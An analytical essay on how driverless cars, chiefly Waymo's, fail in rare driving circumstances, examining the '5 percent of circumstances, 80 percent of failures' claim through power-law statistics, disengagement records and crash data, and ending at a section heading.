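# Rare driving circumstances, autonomous vehicle failures and anomaly detection

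## How a driverless car handles the unusual, and the argument about rare circumstances

A driverless car is a road vehicle controlled by an automated driving system instead of a human. The system is the hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions. The leading driverless taxi service in the United States belongs to Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Waymo reported more than 450,000 paid trips a week in its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), filed in January with California's Public Utilities Commission. Its fleet had 4,488 vehicles by November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

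According to a well-known argument about driverless cars, a small share of unusual circumstances, often put at 5 percent, causes most of the cars' failures, often put at 80 percent. A circumstance here is a kind of driving situation, made up of place, conditions, objects and behaviour, rather than a single event. On this argument, the car itself has to notice when it meets something nobody prepared it for, because neither premade maps nor remote human helpers can cover every such circumstance.

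### One trip

Before Waymo opens service in an area, it makes a high-definition map of the streets, including lane markings, stop signs, kerbs and crosswalks. According to Waymo's public description of the technology, the car compares live sensor readings with this map during a trip to work out its exact position, because satellite positioning can drop out.

Lidar units send out millions of laser pulses and time their return to build a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. Cameras (29 of them on Waymo's Jaguars) pick out traffic lights and construction zones from hundreds of metres away. Radar measures distance and speed, and works in rain, fog and snow. The sensors are designed to overlap because any one of them can be wrong. In an example from Waymo (2021), a camera may detect a stop sign that lidar helps to identify as a reflection in a shop window or part of an advertisement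 on the back of a bus.

The software uses these readings to work out what is nearby, then forecasts several paths that each car, cyclist or pedestrian might take. A planning step then chooses a suitable lane, speed and steering. The software repeats these steps constantly as the car moves.

The system should drive only inside its operational design domain: the roads, weather, speeds and times of day for which its makers designed it. Waymo's domain in California includes every type of road, every speed limit, every hour, and all rain and fog. The only weather it excludes is widespread snow or ice on the roadway. Waymo can also narrow these limits at any time, and it did so in November 2026, when the written domain did not exclude flooded streets. On November 18, water from manholes flooded two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco, and a Waymo stopped in front of the water, blocking one of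 the only passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Several more robotaxis caused jams on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo suspended service in the region the same day (CBS News, 2026, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*). Five days later it paused service again, this time before the rain arrived (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

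When the software cannot interpret a scene, the car can request remote assistance. A person elsewhere looks through the car's cameras and answers a question or suggests a way round, usually without steering the car. According to Waymo's filing, the wait is typically a matter of seconds, and for most requests the car can continue on its own. In very limited cases, such as moving a stranded car from a freeway lane to the shoulder, staff may move it remotely, at very low speed and over a very short distance.

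If the car still cannot continue, or conditions fall outside its limits, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state somewhere reasonably safe. The software chooses the spot using the map and sensor readings of the kerb and traffic, and a second onboard computer can stop the car if the main one fails. The Oak Street car also stopped, but in a lane that other drivers needed. This was a shutdown, in which a driverless vehicle stops or stalls because its software cannot determine how to continue. In test cars with a person in the driver's seat, the less disruptive equivalent is a disengagement, in which automated driving ends and the person takes over.

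### What the training data leaves out

Engineers collect driving data, and a machine-learning program extracts statistical patterns from it, such as what a wet road looks like. Nobody writes these patterns out by hand, so the finished system depends on what the data happened to contain. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years, describes this in his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*.

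Koopman describes a chart on which each dot is a piece of training data, for example about how slippery the road was. Dots from dry days form one cluster and dots from wet days form another. A new dot that lands inside a cluster should cause no trouble. Koopman adds two points outside the clusters. Point A lies between them. It could be a road that is still damp after rain but has no puddles, and the system might treat it as fully dry or fully wet, more or less arbitrarily. Point B lies far from both clusters. It could be a flooded or frozen road, and the data offers no basis for any response. Both points are out-of-distribution, which means that they come from conditions other than those that produced the training data. Real driving data has far more than two dimensions, and Koopman offers the chart only as an aid to intuition.

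The two points pose different problems for anomaly detection, which means automatically recognizing that an input or situation differs from what the system treats as normal. A detector that measured distance from the nearest training data would easily catch the flood, but it could well miss the damp road, which looks much like two things that appear thousands of times in that data.

More data is the usual remedy, and it should help with damp roads. It helps less with events that are part of ordinary driving but too rare to appear in the sample, such as spilled oil on a dry road. Koopman compares this to a lottery. The results of a million Powerball tickets would almost certainly include no grand prize, even though the prize exists, because the odds are about 1 in 292 million per ticket, or roughly 1 in 300 for a million tickets.

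A distribution has a heavy tail when its rare items are so numerous or so large that together they are too important to ignore. One common form is the power law, in which probability falls as a fixed power of size or rank. The missing mass is the total probability of everything that has not yet appeared in the data.

### The argument in five premises

1. Failures concentrate in unusual circumstances. These account for a much larger share of shutdowns and crashes than of exposure, the miles or hours that the cars drive in them.
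2. Such circumstances are too many and too varied for anyone to list, test or train away.
3. Maps made in advance cannot cover them.
4. Remote helpers cannot cover them.
5. So the car must detect that it is in one.

The fifth claim is the conclusion, and it depends on some premises more than others. The car would need anomaly detection even if premise 4 were false and a remote helper could sort out any scene, because the helper would still mostly wait for a request, and a car that mistakes a flood for a wet road sends none. (Koopman's first condition for remote help is that the car recognise when to ask.) If premise 2 were false, and engineers could train the car to handle every rare circumstance, there would be nothing left to detect. Premise 1 determines how useful detection is. If most failures happened on plain roads in good weather, even a perfect detector would prevent few of them.

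Engineers accepted part of premise 2 early on. Google's team admitted in *How do we prepare for rare and odd situations on the road?* (2015) that they would not see everything even in a million miles of testing, so they created unusual situations themselves. They had people jump out of a portable toilet beside the test track, then used simulation to vary the pedestrian's height and angle of approach.

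In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that a heavy tail of surprises could defeat any simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing, and that cars would need a way to detect that they had met a surprise. Squair (2018), in a mailing-list post titled *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, passed on a corollary of Koopman's: very rare events start to show when the fleet grows tenfold. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, called the long tail a critical bottleneck on the way to human-level safety. In a conference talk, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2024) said that engineers who list the known hazards within an operational design domain, and leave a margin around each, have designed for a closed world, whereas the key challenge of an open world is novelty. He gave the example of the OneWheel, a one-wheeled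 electric board.

Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, accepts premise 2 but resists the conclusion. He told Tech Brew in early 2026 that trying to collect every odd case is like playing Pokémon, and that it fails because new situations never stop coming. He wants a car that can reason its way through a scene it has never encountered, as a sixteen-year-old fresh from driving lessons can. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, hopes for much the same from end-to-end AI, in which a single trained model runs from sensor readings to driving decisions. Waymo (2024), in an account of its AI work, also treats rare scenarios as part of the job and says its goal is a system that handles them consistently and reliably. A car that managed this would have little use for an alarm, but the alarm would matter even more in a car that reasoned badly and with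 confidence.

An essay on Robohub disputes premise 2, arguing that when a team discovers that its car has made a mistake, it fixes the software, and that particular mistake will generally never happen again. The essay allows for exceptions, but Waymo's experience in 2026 fits this claim poorly. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the company issued the recall in June after several cars had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo's cars had eleven more incidents in closed lanes, according to Rivers, who takes the count from the documents of a further recall.

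Other evidence counts against premise 1. Many manufacturers' cars have shown phantom braking, a sudden hard stop for no obvious reason, and IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* describes the cause as still a mystery. Waymo's claim to have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers doesn't affect the premise, which is about the circumstances in which failures occur rather than how many there are.

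Koopman only partly supports the argument. He calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero" and doubts that robotaxis are viable for general use without it, so he does not fully accept premise 4 as stated.

### What "unusual" can mean

People on both sides of the argument switch between several meanings of "rare". A circumstance is rare if cars seldom encounter it. Olson's example is someone walking down the street with a disco ball, which few cars will ever meet and which causes no harm if the car drives past. Danger depends on what can go wrong and how badly, and many dangerous circumstances are common. Small children walk to school through four-way stops every weekday, and drivers there have to take extra care.

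Koopman defines an edge case as anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it, however common it may be on the street, so what counts as one depends on the system as much as on the road. Shorts in winter would qualify, and so would high-visibility vests if the training drives had avoided construction zones. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor roadworks. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) mentions a light haze that a human driver would hardly notice. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) gives the example of a standing pedestrian who travels at 20 miles an hour.

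The definition is a good one for engineers, but it makes premise 1 true automatically. Koopman adds that, equipment defects aside, any mistake by the car means by definition that it has met an edge case. If "unusual" has that meaning, failures must concentrate in unusual circumstances, and no count of crashes could prove otherwise. Premise 1 is a factual claim only if "unusual" means rarely encountered in driving, with the rarity measured before anyone looks at the failures. Koopman's sense fits premises 2 and 5 better, because training and detection both depend on what the system has failed to learn.

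Some edge cases contain no new objects. Koopman gives the example of a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any good training set will include. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is just resting a hand on it, the car should stop, wait for the person to let go and cross (if they intend to), and then drive on. If the person is a road worker holding up a loose pole, the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The two scenes can look almost identical but require different behaviour. A high-visibility jacket would help to tell them apart. So would a construction zone, though it may be hidden round a corner, or a map that shows no permanent sign at that spot, if the map is right.

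Stop signs present many such problems. According to the computer-vision company Roboflow, Andrej Karpathy, as Tesla's AI director, showed examples from the company's data of stop signs mounted on school buses, on swinging gates and in workers' hands. An alarm that checked each object separately against the training data would miss the worker's sign, because the person, the pole and the sign are all familiar. It would have to detect how they are arranged relative to one another. Waymo's second recall of November 2026 seems to involve a related problem. Its cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, though neither a police officer nor a raised hand is unusual on a city street.

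## What "5 percent of circumstances, 80 percent of failures" means in numbers

Nobody seems to have published data supporting the 5 and 80 percent figures. They are a rule of thumb, probably related to the 80/20 rule, which the management consultant Joseph Juran developed in 1941 after reading Vilfredo Pareto, who had found that 20 percent of Italy's population owned about 80 percent of its land. Others in the field use different numbers to express much the same idea. Scheier (2022), in *Q&A*, writes of a final 1 percent of difficult or ambiguous situations, and Koopman, in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, describes the last 2 percent as the hard part.

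Such a figure would be hard to get from public records, because it requires sorting every failure by circumstance and knowing how long the cars spent in each circumstance. Companies that test automated cars describe their disengagements in substantially varying detail, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2024). The report suggests that they should consistently describe the scenario, the road, the weather and the traffic. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites a breakdown from Boggs and colleagues by the part of the system at fault: planning 35 percent, hardware and software 26, perception 21 and control 7. A planning error can happen on a flooded street or an empty dry one, so this breakdown doesn't show what share of failures happened in rare circumstances.

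The claim itself can mean three different things:

- 5 percent of driving time holds 80 percent of the failures.
- 5 percent of the kinds of circumstance cause 80 percent of the failures. This would be good news, because engineers can work through a short list.
- Most failures come from a vast number of kinds, each of which hardly ever happens. This is the bad news that the argument needs for its second premise, that nobody can list, test or train away the unusual.

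### Five percent of driving time

Take a fleet that drives a million miles at a steady speed and fails 100 times. If 5 percent of the driving holds 80 percent of the failures, then 80 of them fall in 50,000 unusual miles, or one every 625 miles. The other 20 fall in 950,000 ordinary miles, or one every 47,500. Unusual driving is therefore 76 times as dangerous as ordinary driving:

(0.80 / 0.05) / (0.20 / 0.95) = 16 / 0.21 ≈ 76

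If this fleet never failed in the unusual 5 percent of circumstances, it would have 80 percent fewer failures, compared with only 20 percent fewer if it never failed in ordinary driving.

The ratio of 76 is unreliable because it depends on two guessed numbers, and small changes in them can move it by a factor of nine. If unusual driving still accounts for 80 percent of failures but makes up only Koopman's 2 percent of the time, the ratio rises to 196. With Scheier's 1 percent, it rises to 396. If unusual driving stays at 5 percent of the time but accounts for 70 percent of failures, the ratio falls to 44.

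The split also shifts as the cars improve. If engineers halve the failures in ordinary driving and change nothing else, the fleet fails 90 times instead of 100. Unusual driving still accounts for 80 of those failures, so its share rises from 80 to 89 percent even though it is no more dangerous than before. A rising share may therefore only mean that a company has reduced failures in ordinary driving, and a figure that held for test cars in 2018 may not hold for robotaxis in 2026.

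This arithmetic is the same whether the 5 percent consists of many kinds of circumstance or only one, such as heavy rain. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in remarks that appeared in Communications of the ACM, said that driverless cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but had difficulty with snow, rain or something they had not seen before. Engineers can list rain and snow and work on them for years, but the last category is open-ended, and the case for anomaly detection rests mostly on it.

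### A short list of bad kinds

Suppose instead that engineers list every kind of circumstance, count the failures in each and sort the list from most failures to fewest. The claim then means that the top 5 percent of the list accounts for 80 percent of the failures. If the list had 1,000 kinds, eliminating the failures in the top 50 would cut total failures by 80 percent.

The Pareto distribution, the simplest power law, is a common model for lists like this. The share of kinds of circumstances with more than x failures is (m/x)^a, where m is the smallest count on the list and a is the exponent. Doubling x divides that share by 2^a. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail, with more of the failures concentrated in a few kinds.

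Finding what the worst share p of kinds holds takes two steps. Setting (m/x)^a equal to p gives the cut-off, x = m·p^(−1/a). Adding up all failures above that cut-off and dividing by the total then gives

share of failures = p^(1 − 1/a)

as long as a is greater than 1. (At 1 or below, the average number of failures per kind is infinite and the formula breaks down.) For 5 percent to hold 80 percent, 1 − 1/a must equal ln 0.80 / ln 0.05, which is about 0.074, so a is about 1.08. The familiar 20/80 split needs about 1.16. The two exponents look close, but with 1.16 the worst 5 percent of kinds would hold only 66 percent of the failures. Both values are also near the point where the average stops existing, and there a single enormous kind can dominate a sample. A year of failure counts would be a poor guide to the true split.

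Some evidence does suggest that a short list of circumstances accounts for many failures. According to Nexar's *The Miles That Matter*, early developers improved their cars by analysing Pareto charts, which are bar charts that rank the causes of disengagements from most to least frequent. Tech Brew points out that many robotaxi mishaps involve fairly common situations, such as school buses.

A more direct attempt uses simulation. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), supported by the driverless-truck company Torc Robotics, used two search methods to find collisions involving commercial planning software. It then applied principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of data. This gave a set of basic failure patterns, called "eigenfailures", which produced collisions again in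 the same scenarios and in similar ones. The researchers want to train the search on a larger variety of scenarios, and they list mode collapse, in which a search keeps returning the same few answers, as a problem still to address. A search with that fault would produce a short list of failures however many exist.

A short list of circumstances also helps only if the fixes work. *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that in some cases even a software fix hasn't solved a Waymo problem. The closed freeway lanes that led to two recalls in one year are a fairly clear example.

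The figure "5 percent of kinds" also depends on what counts as one kind, and there is no settled definition. To count distinct failures, *Dynasto* (2026), a tool that searches for failures in simulated driving, first describes each crash by the relative positions and speeds of the two vehicles in the last moments before impact, and drops near-duplicates. Under this description, two crashes in which a car cuts in at slightly different sideways distances can still count as separate failures. *Dynasto* therefore also translates each crash into a sequence of events, such as the cars running side by side, and groups crashes with similar sequences.

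The choice of categories can reverse the headline figure. Suppose five of 100 kinds of circumstance cause 80 percent of the failures. If someone divides each of those five into 100 finer kinds, by weather, time of day, angle and so on, and leaves the other 95 alone, the list grows to 595 kinds. The same 80 percent of failures now come from 500 of them, or 84 percent of the list. A claim about a percentage of kinds therefore has no fixed meaning until someone publishes the categories, preferably before counting the failures.

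### Why a lopsided split does not prove a power law

Many different distributions put 80 percent of failures in the worst 5 percent of kinds of circumstances, so it is a mistake to infer a power law from that figure alone, as people often do. The table below compares three such distributions. In the two-level case, the five worst kinds in every hundred are equally bad and the other 95 are equally mild. In the lognormal case, the logarithms of the failure counts follow a bell curve. The last column shows the power law, a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.08.

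| Worst share of kinds | Two levels | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1.6 percent of failures | 27 percent | 60 percent |
| 1 percent | 16 percent | 56 percent | 71 percent |
| 5 percent | 80 percent | 80 percent | 80 percent |
| 20 percent | 83 percent | 95 percent | 89 percent |

The lognormal and the power law are both heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential decay. The two-level case has no tail. Telling the three apart would require the whole curve, especially its far end, where data are scarcest.

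Chance alone can also produce a lopsided split. If 20 failures fall at random across 100 equally dangerous kinds of circumstances, about 82 kinds will have none and one or two will have more than one. The "worst" 5 percent will then account for about a third of the failures, and the "worst" 20 percent for all of them. An engineer who prioritized the kinds with the most failures would be responding to random variation. Serious crashes of driverless cars are few enough for this to be a real risk.

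### A list with no end

Rare circumstances can add up to frequent failures even if they don't follow a power law. If a million kinds of circumstance each made a car fail once in 100 million miles, together they would cause a failure every 100 miles on average. Each kind would be too rare to merit attention on its own, and finding and fixing a thousand of them would lower the failure rate by only 0.1 percent. Tech Brew similarly describes edge cases as theoretically "infinite in variety."

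Writers on the subject usually have a less even picture in mind, which is Zipf's law. It is a power law for ranks: the item in place i on a list occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−β). With β equal to 1, the second item is half as common as the first and the tenth a tenth as common, which is roughly true of words in English. (It is closely related to the Pareto distribution. Counts with a Pareto exponent of a fall into Zipf's pattern when sorted, with β equal to 1/a.)

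Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, assumes such a law for driving as part of a theory of learning in its essay *Driving the Long Tail*, with β = 1.25 as an example. Mobileye notes that this value brings one of the theory's predictions into "the empirical ballpark", which is indirect support at best. Its *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* also assumes that scenarios are heavy-tailed. *Edge Cases in Autonomous Driving*, by the data-labelling company Kognic, states without qualification that driving scenarios follow a power law and supports this with a chart it labels as illustrative.

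Mobileye's formula describes how often situations occur. If kinds of failure followed the same distribution, with β = 1.25 and an unlimited number of kinds, the ten most common would account for about half of all failures, and the 360 or so most common would account for 80 percent. A team would need to fix about 5,700 kinds to cover 90 percent of failures and about 57 million to cover 99 percent. Each time the team halved the remaining failures, the total number of fixes needed would grow sixteenfold.

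The same fleet can have both a short list of circumstances that cause most of its failures and an endless list that cause the rest. A company that only needs its cars to fail a fifth as often can get there with a few hundred repairs, and may reasonably believe that the long tail is a myth. Repairs can't produce a hundredfold improvement, though. Which improvement a driverless taxi service needs depends on how good its cars already are and how safe they have to be, and neither can be worked out from the 5 and 80 percent figures.

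As Waymo deployed cars to 15 American cities, they kept encountering situations they had no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). This would happen if the list of such situations were endless, but also if it were long but finite and the company kept opening in new cities. The reports are therefore weaker evidence for an endless list than they first appear.

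### The power law that researchers have measured

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, found something close to a power law in real driving data. They trained a neural network to predict a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead from the last 12 time steps (2.4 seconds) of its motion. The network also predicted a standard deviation, the typical size of its own error. The researchers then divided each actual error by that standard deviation, so a result of 5 means that the vehicle braked, accelerated or swerved five standard deviations away from the forecast.

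With σ for the size of such a deviation and δ for the probability that a deviation exceeds it, their formula is

|σ| = s(δ^k − 1)

where s is a positive scale (the paper's own letter for it is a) and k is a negative number that sets how heavy the tail is. Solving for the probability gives δ = (1 + |σ|/s)^(1/k). The "shift" in the paper's title is the −1, which makes the probability exactly 1 when the deviation is zero. For large deviations the formula behaves like an ordinary power law with an exponent of 1/|k|.

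Chen and colleagues fitted this to nine datasets from automated vehicles in the United States and Europe, including recordings from Waymo and from cars driving in a platoon, and to data on human driving on German highways, on a Chinese freeway and at intersections. The fit was good, with an average R-squared (where 1 is perfect) of 0.976 for automated vehicles and 0.972 for people. The lowest values were 0.864 and 0.741, respectively. A Gaussian, the bell curve that many traffic simulators assume, underestimated the probability of deviations beyond five standard deviations by a factor of about 71,000 on average. Two other heavy-tailed distributions, the Laplace and Student's t, were off by roughly a factor of ten.

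The factor of 71,000 is probably due in part to errors in the neural network's forecasts. By Chebyshev's inequality, if a forecast has the right average and standard deviation, at most 1 in 25 outcomes can lie five or more standard deviations from the average, whatever the shape of the distribution. The curve fitted to MicroSimACC, one of the American datasets, puts about one in five outcomes that far out. The network must therefore have misjudged the average or the standard deviation quite badly on that data, and a bell curve of the correct width would have done much better. The tail exponents range from about 1.2 to about 67, and a curve with an exponent of 67 is hard to distinguish from exponential decay, so "power law" is a loose description of some of the fits.

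The simulations are more convincing. When Chen and colleagues used a Gaussian distribution to generate the deviations of simulated human drivers, 35.3 million miles of traffic produced no crashes. The shifted power law produced about 3.1 crashes per million miles, compared with a real rate of around 2. For simulated automated vehicles, the rate was 1.3, compared with a reference range of 0.6 to 1.0. Simulated drivers apparently need heavy-tailed lapses to crash at a realistic rate.

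But these findings concern acceleration a fifth of a second ahead. They don't count kinds of circumstance, so they don't prove that those kinds follow a power law. Acceleration could have heavy tails even on a road where only one kind of thing ever went wrong. A child who runs out from behind a parked van appears in such data only as hard braking, grouped with hard braking for every other reason. The Waymo that stopped in front of the water on Oak Street might hardly appear at all, because a car that slows down smoothly and then stands still is easy to predict.

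### Whether the shape matters

Liu and Feng complain that people use the phrase "long-tail challenge" loosely, without a formal definition, and argue that the shape of the distribution, long tail or not, "is not essential". In their view, the difficulty is that safety-critical events are rare and driving involves an enormous number of variables, so most of the data contains very little information about those events. They support this with a theorem on how rarity makes training noisier.

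They seem to be right about learning from data. A car that meets a runaway shopping trolley once in ten million miles has almost nothing to learn from, whether or not the frequencies of other rare events follow a power law. The million equally rare kinds described above have no long tail in the statistical sense, yet they would be harder for a repair team to deal with than kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law.

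The distribution still matters, so the objection goes too far if it means that we can ignore it. Rarity in the theorem is a single number, the total probability of all critical events. It would be the same for a fleet whose failures all involved that trolley as for a fleet with the same number of failures from a million different causes. The first fleet's engineers could push a trolley across a test track until the car handled it, much as Google's team did with people jumping out of a portable toilet. The second fleet's engineers would have no particular event to stage. Even within Zipf's law, the exponent makes a huge difference. Covering 99 percent of failures would mean fixing 57 million kinds if β = 1.25, but only 61 if β = 2. Premise 2 is true for the flatter curve (β = 1.25) and false for the steeper one (β = 2), and nobody has measured which curve describes driving.

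## What the record of stoppages and crashes shows

California requires companies that test automated cars on its public roads to file a yearly list of disengagements and a separate report on each collision. Federal rules also require crash reports for driverless cars already in service. These records were not designed to test the first premise, that failures concentrate in unusual circumstances. The premise also needs separate tests for shutdowns and crashes, because they are almost opposite errors. A car that stops whenever its software is uncertain will stall often but rarely hit anything.

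### Takeovers in test cars

The early disengagement reports are now mostly of historical interest. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) analysed the California filings for September 2014 to November 2016. The 144 cars of twelve manufacturers drove 1,116,605 miles in automated mode, with 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. Each manufacturer used its own format, so the researchers turned the scanned forms into text and wrote a program that matched phrases in each entry to a list of faults.

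Banerjee and colleagues attributed 64 percent of the disengagements to machine learning, with about 44 percent due to perception and 20 percent to planning and control. Most of the rest came from computer problems, such as frozen software or a failed sensor. Their breakdown, like that of Boggs and colleagues, omits the driving circumstances. They counted an undetected construction zone or emergency vehicle under perception, along with a misread traffic light.

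Waymo drove 1,060,200 of the miles in the table and reported 464 disengagements. The other companies together drove 5 percent of the miles and reported 91 percent of the disengagements. This split resembles the famous 5/80 pattern, but the 5 percent here is other companies' test driving, and rare circumstances may have played no part.

Disengagements were also a poor guide to accidents. Mercedes-Benz and Bosch reported 3,427 disengagements in about 4,300 miles, and no accidents. Waymo had 25 of the 42 accidents. All the accidents happened at low speed near junctions on city streets, and most were minor rear-end or side-swipe collisions. One happened during an ordinary right turn. A Waymo prototype signalled, stopped, and then crept forward to get a better view of the cross traffic. The driver behind thought it was going and drove into the back of it.

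The US Department of Transportation later studied 14,778 California disengagement reports from 2022 and 2023. The person in the driver's seat had started 86 percent of the disengagements, sometimes purely out of caution. Apple filed 73 percent of the 2022 reports and 49 percent of the 2023 reports. Companies reused their wording so heavily that only 4 percent of the reports had distinct descriptions.

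The department attributed only about 1 percent of disengagements to factors outside the automated driving system, such as construction zones, obstacles and other people's bad driving. This does not seriously weaken premise 1, because the categories record what was to blame for a disengagement rather than the circumstances around it. If a car misjudges the path of a lorry pulling out of a construction zone, for example, the disengagement counts as a prediction error and the construction zone does not appear in the statistics.

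Counts of disengagements mislead in several other ways:

- Companies decide for themselves what to report. Waymo simulates what would have happened if the driver had not stepped in, and leaves out cases where the answer is nothing bad.
- A nervous driver produces more disengagements than a relaxed one in the same car.
- Test routes change. City streets accounted for 60 percent of disengagements in 2022 and 24 percent in 2023, and a company could lower its rate just by moving its tests to easier roads.
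- A takeover ends the experiment. Nobody finds out whether the car would have crashed, stalled or sorted itself out.

### Thirty takeovers on one suburban route

A small field test from Munich avoids some of these problems because the researchers could inspect the software. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a Volkswagen van fitted with cameras, lidar and an adapted version of Autoware, an open-source automated driving system. Over four days in September 2025, the van made 26 trips on a suburban route of up to 9.9 kilometres, with city streets, a rural road, a stretch of highway and 13 traffic lights. A safety driver sat at the wheel, and a remote operator could step in.

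The van drove 236 kilometres in automated mode, with 30 disengagements, about one every 8 kilometres. An expert later reviewed the recordings and gave each event a main cause and one of five levels of seriousness, from a narrowly avoided accident to an unnecessary takeover.

Perception errors caused 12 of the 30 cases. In eight of them, the software lost track of an object it had already detected. In one of these eight, the object was a bus directly ahead, and the van began to accelerate towards it. In the other four, the software misread traffic lights. Planning errors caused eight cases, including six in which the van got stuck behind vehicles standing in its lane because the software could not tell a parked car from one waiting in a queue. Hardware faults caused three cases and a positioning error caused one. In the remaining six, the safety driver intervened although the van was driving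 safely and legally.

None of these incidents seems to have required anything more unusual than a bus, a traffic light or a badly parked car. Seegert and colleagues describe some of the errors as rare anomalies. They were rare in the sense that the van passed 312 of 316 traffic lights without a disengagement, but they occurred in common circumstances. On a route with 13 lights, a failure at one light in 79 means a disengagement roughly every six trips, all of it in everyday traffic.

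This is decent evidence against premise 1 for an immature system, but much weaker evidence about a mature one. The van would have had only about a 2 percent chance of meeting something that occurs once in 10,000 kilometres. It also had many ordinary failures left to fix, which lowers the share of failures that happened in unusual circumstances.

### Where the injury crashes happen

Waymo's driverless fleet is the obvious example of a mature system. The company's latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel, up to June 2026. It takes its own crashes from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. It takes human drivers' crashes from police records in the same areas, adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves out freeways. For injury crashes, it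 also raises the human figure to allow for the 32 percent that nobody reports to the police.

By this count, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82 percent fewer, or about 183 crashes where average human drivers would have had about 1,024. Waymo's cars had 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about 3 compared with 58. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The study's rate for Waymo is nearly twice the injury crash rate above, so it presumably included milder crashes as well.

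Waymo also sorts most of the injury crashes by type:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 |
| Secondary (follows an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 |
| Vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Others listed | 20 | 3 |

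Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the crashes expected from human drivers but nearly half of Waymo's. Waymo had 48 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes than expected from human drivers, compared with 96 percent fewer junction crashes.

Waymo regards fault as a legal question and doesn't publish who ran into whom, but the airbag figures are a strong hint. An airbag went off in some vehicle in 34 of the front-to-rear crashes, but Waymo's own airbags went off in only about 13 crashes of any type. So in at least 21 of the 34, airbags went off only in other vehicles. Front airbags respond to a blow from the front, so other drivers probably ran into the back of a Waymo in most of these cases.

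It is unknown how many of the 183 injury crashes happened in unusual circumstances, because the crash types describe how the vehicles collided but not why. A car hit from behind is recorded as a front-to-rear crash whether it had braked for a red light or stopped in front of a flood.

For the 80 percent figure to hold, about 146 of the 183 crashes in the table must have happened in unusual circumstances. Only 95 were something other than front-to-rear, so even if all of those count, at least 51 of the 88 front-to-rear crashes must count too. That is possible if strange scenes often make the cars brake abruptly. But front-to-rear crashes are also common in normal traffic, and I know of no evidence that most of these 88 happened in unusual circumstances.

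### What a low average leaves open

Waymo bases its claim to be safe on what engineers call a safety case, rather than on these comparisons. Before it releases a new version of its software, it assembles a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough to drive without a human. The standard is an "absence of unreasonable risk". Staff break down the possible hazards, set an acceptable limit for each and check the evidence against it. Waymo later uses the crash figures to test whether that process worked.

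Waymo uses the crash figures to answer people who doubt that its cars can cope with difficult situations. It argues that its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly encounter pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars and other drivers running red lights. If the cars could not handle many of these situations, Waymo says, their crash rate would not be so far below the human one. Insurance claims, which depend more on fault, are also lower. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 25 million miles and found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers.

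This argument is good for common dangers but weaker for circumstances that make up very little of the driving. Suppose the cars spend one mile in 10,000 at emergency scenes and injure someone there 100 times as often per mile as they do overall. Over 271.3 million miles, they would drive about 27,000 miles at emergency scenes and have about two injury crashes there. Without those two crashes, the overall reduction would be 82.3 percent instead of 82.1. Yet at emergency scenes the cars would be about 18 times as dangerous as the average human driver is on an average mile.

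Even a simple split by city shows differences that are lost in the average. Waymo's injury crashes were 90 percent below the human figure in San Francisco but 65 percent below it in Los Angeles. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, according to Quartz (2026).

Shutdowns barely appear in the comparison. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its own car, to match the police records. A robotaxi can therefore block an ambulance for ten minutes, or force another driver to swerve into a lamp post, without adding to the count. If somebody drives into the stationary car, the crash is counted like any other.

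### Emergency scenes, floodwater and police signals

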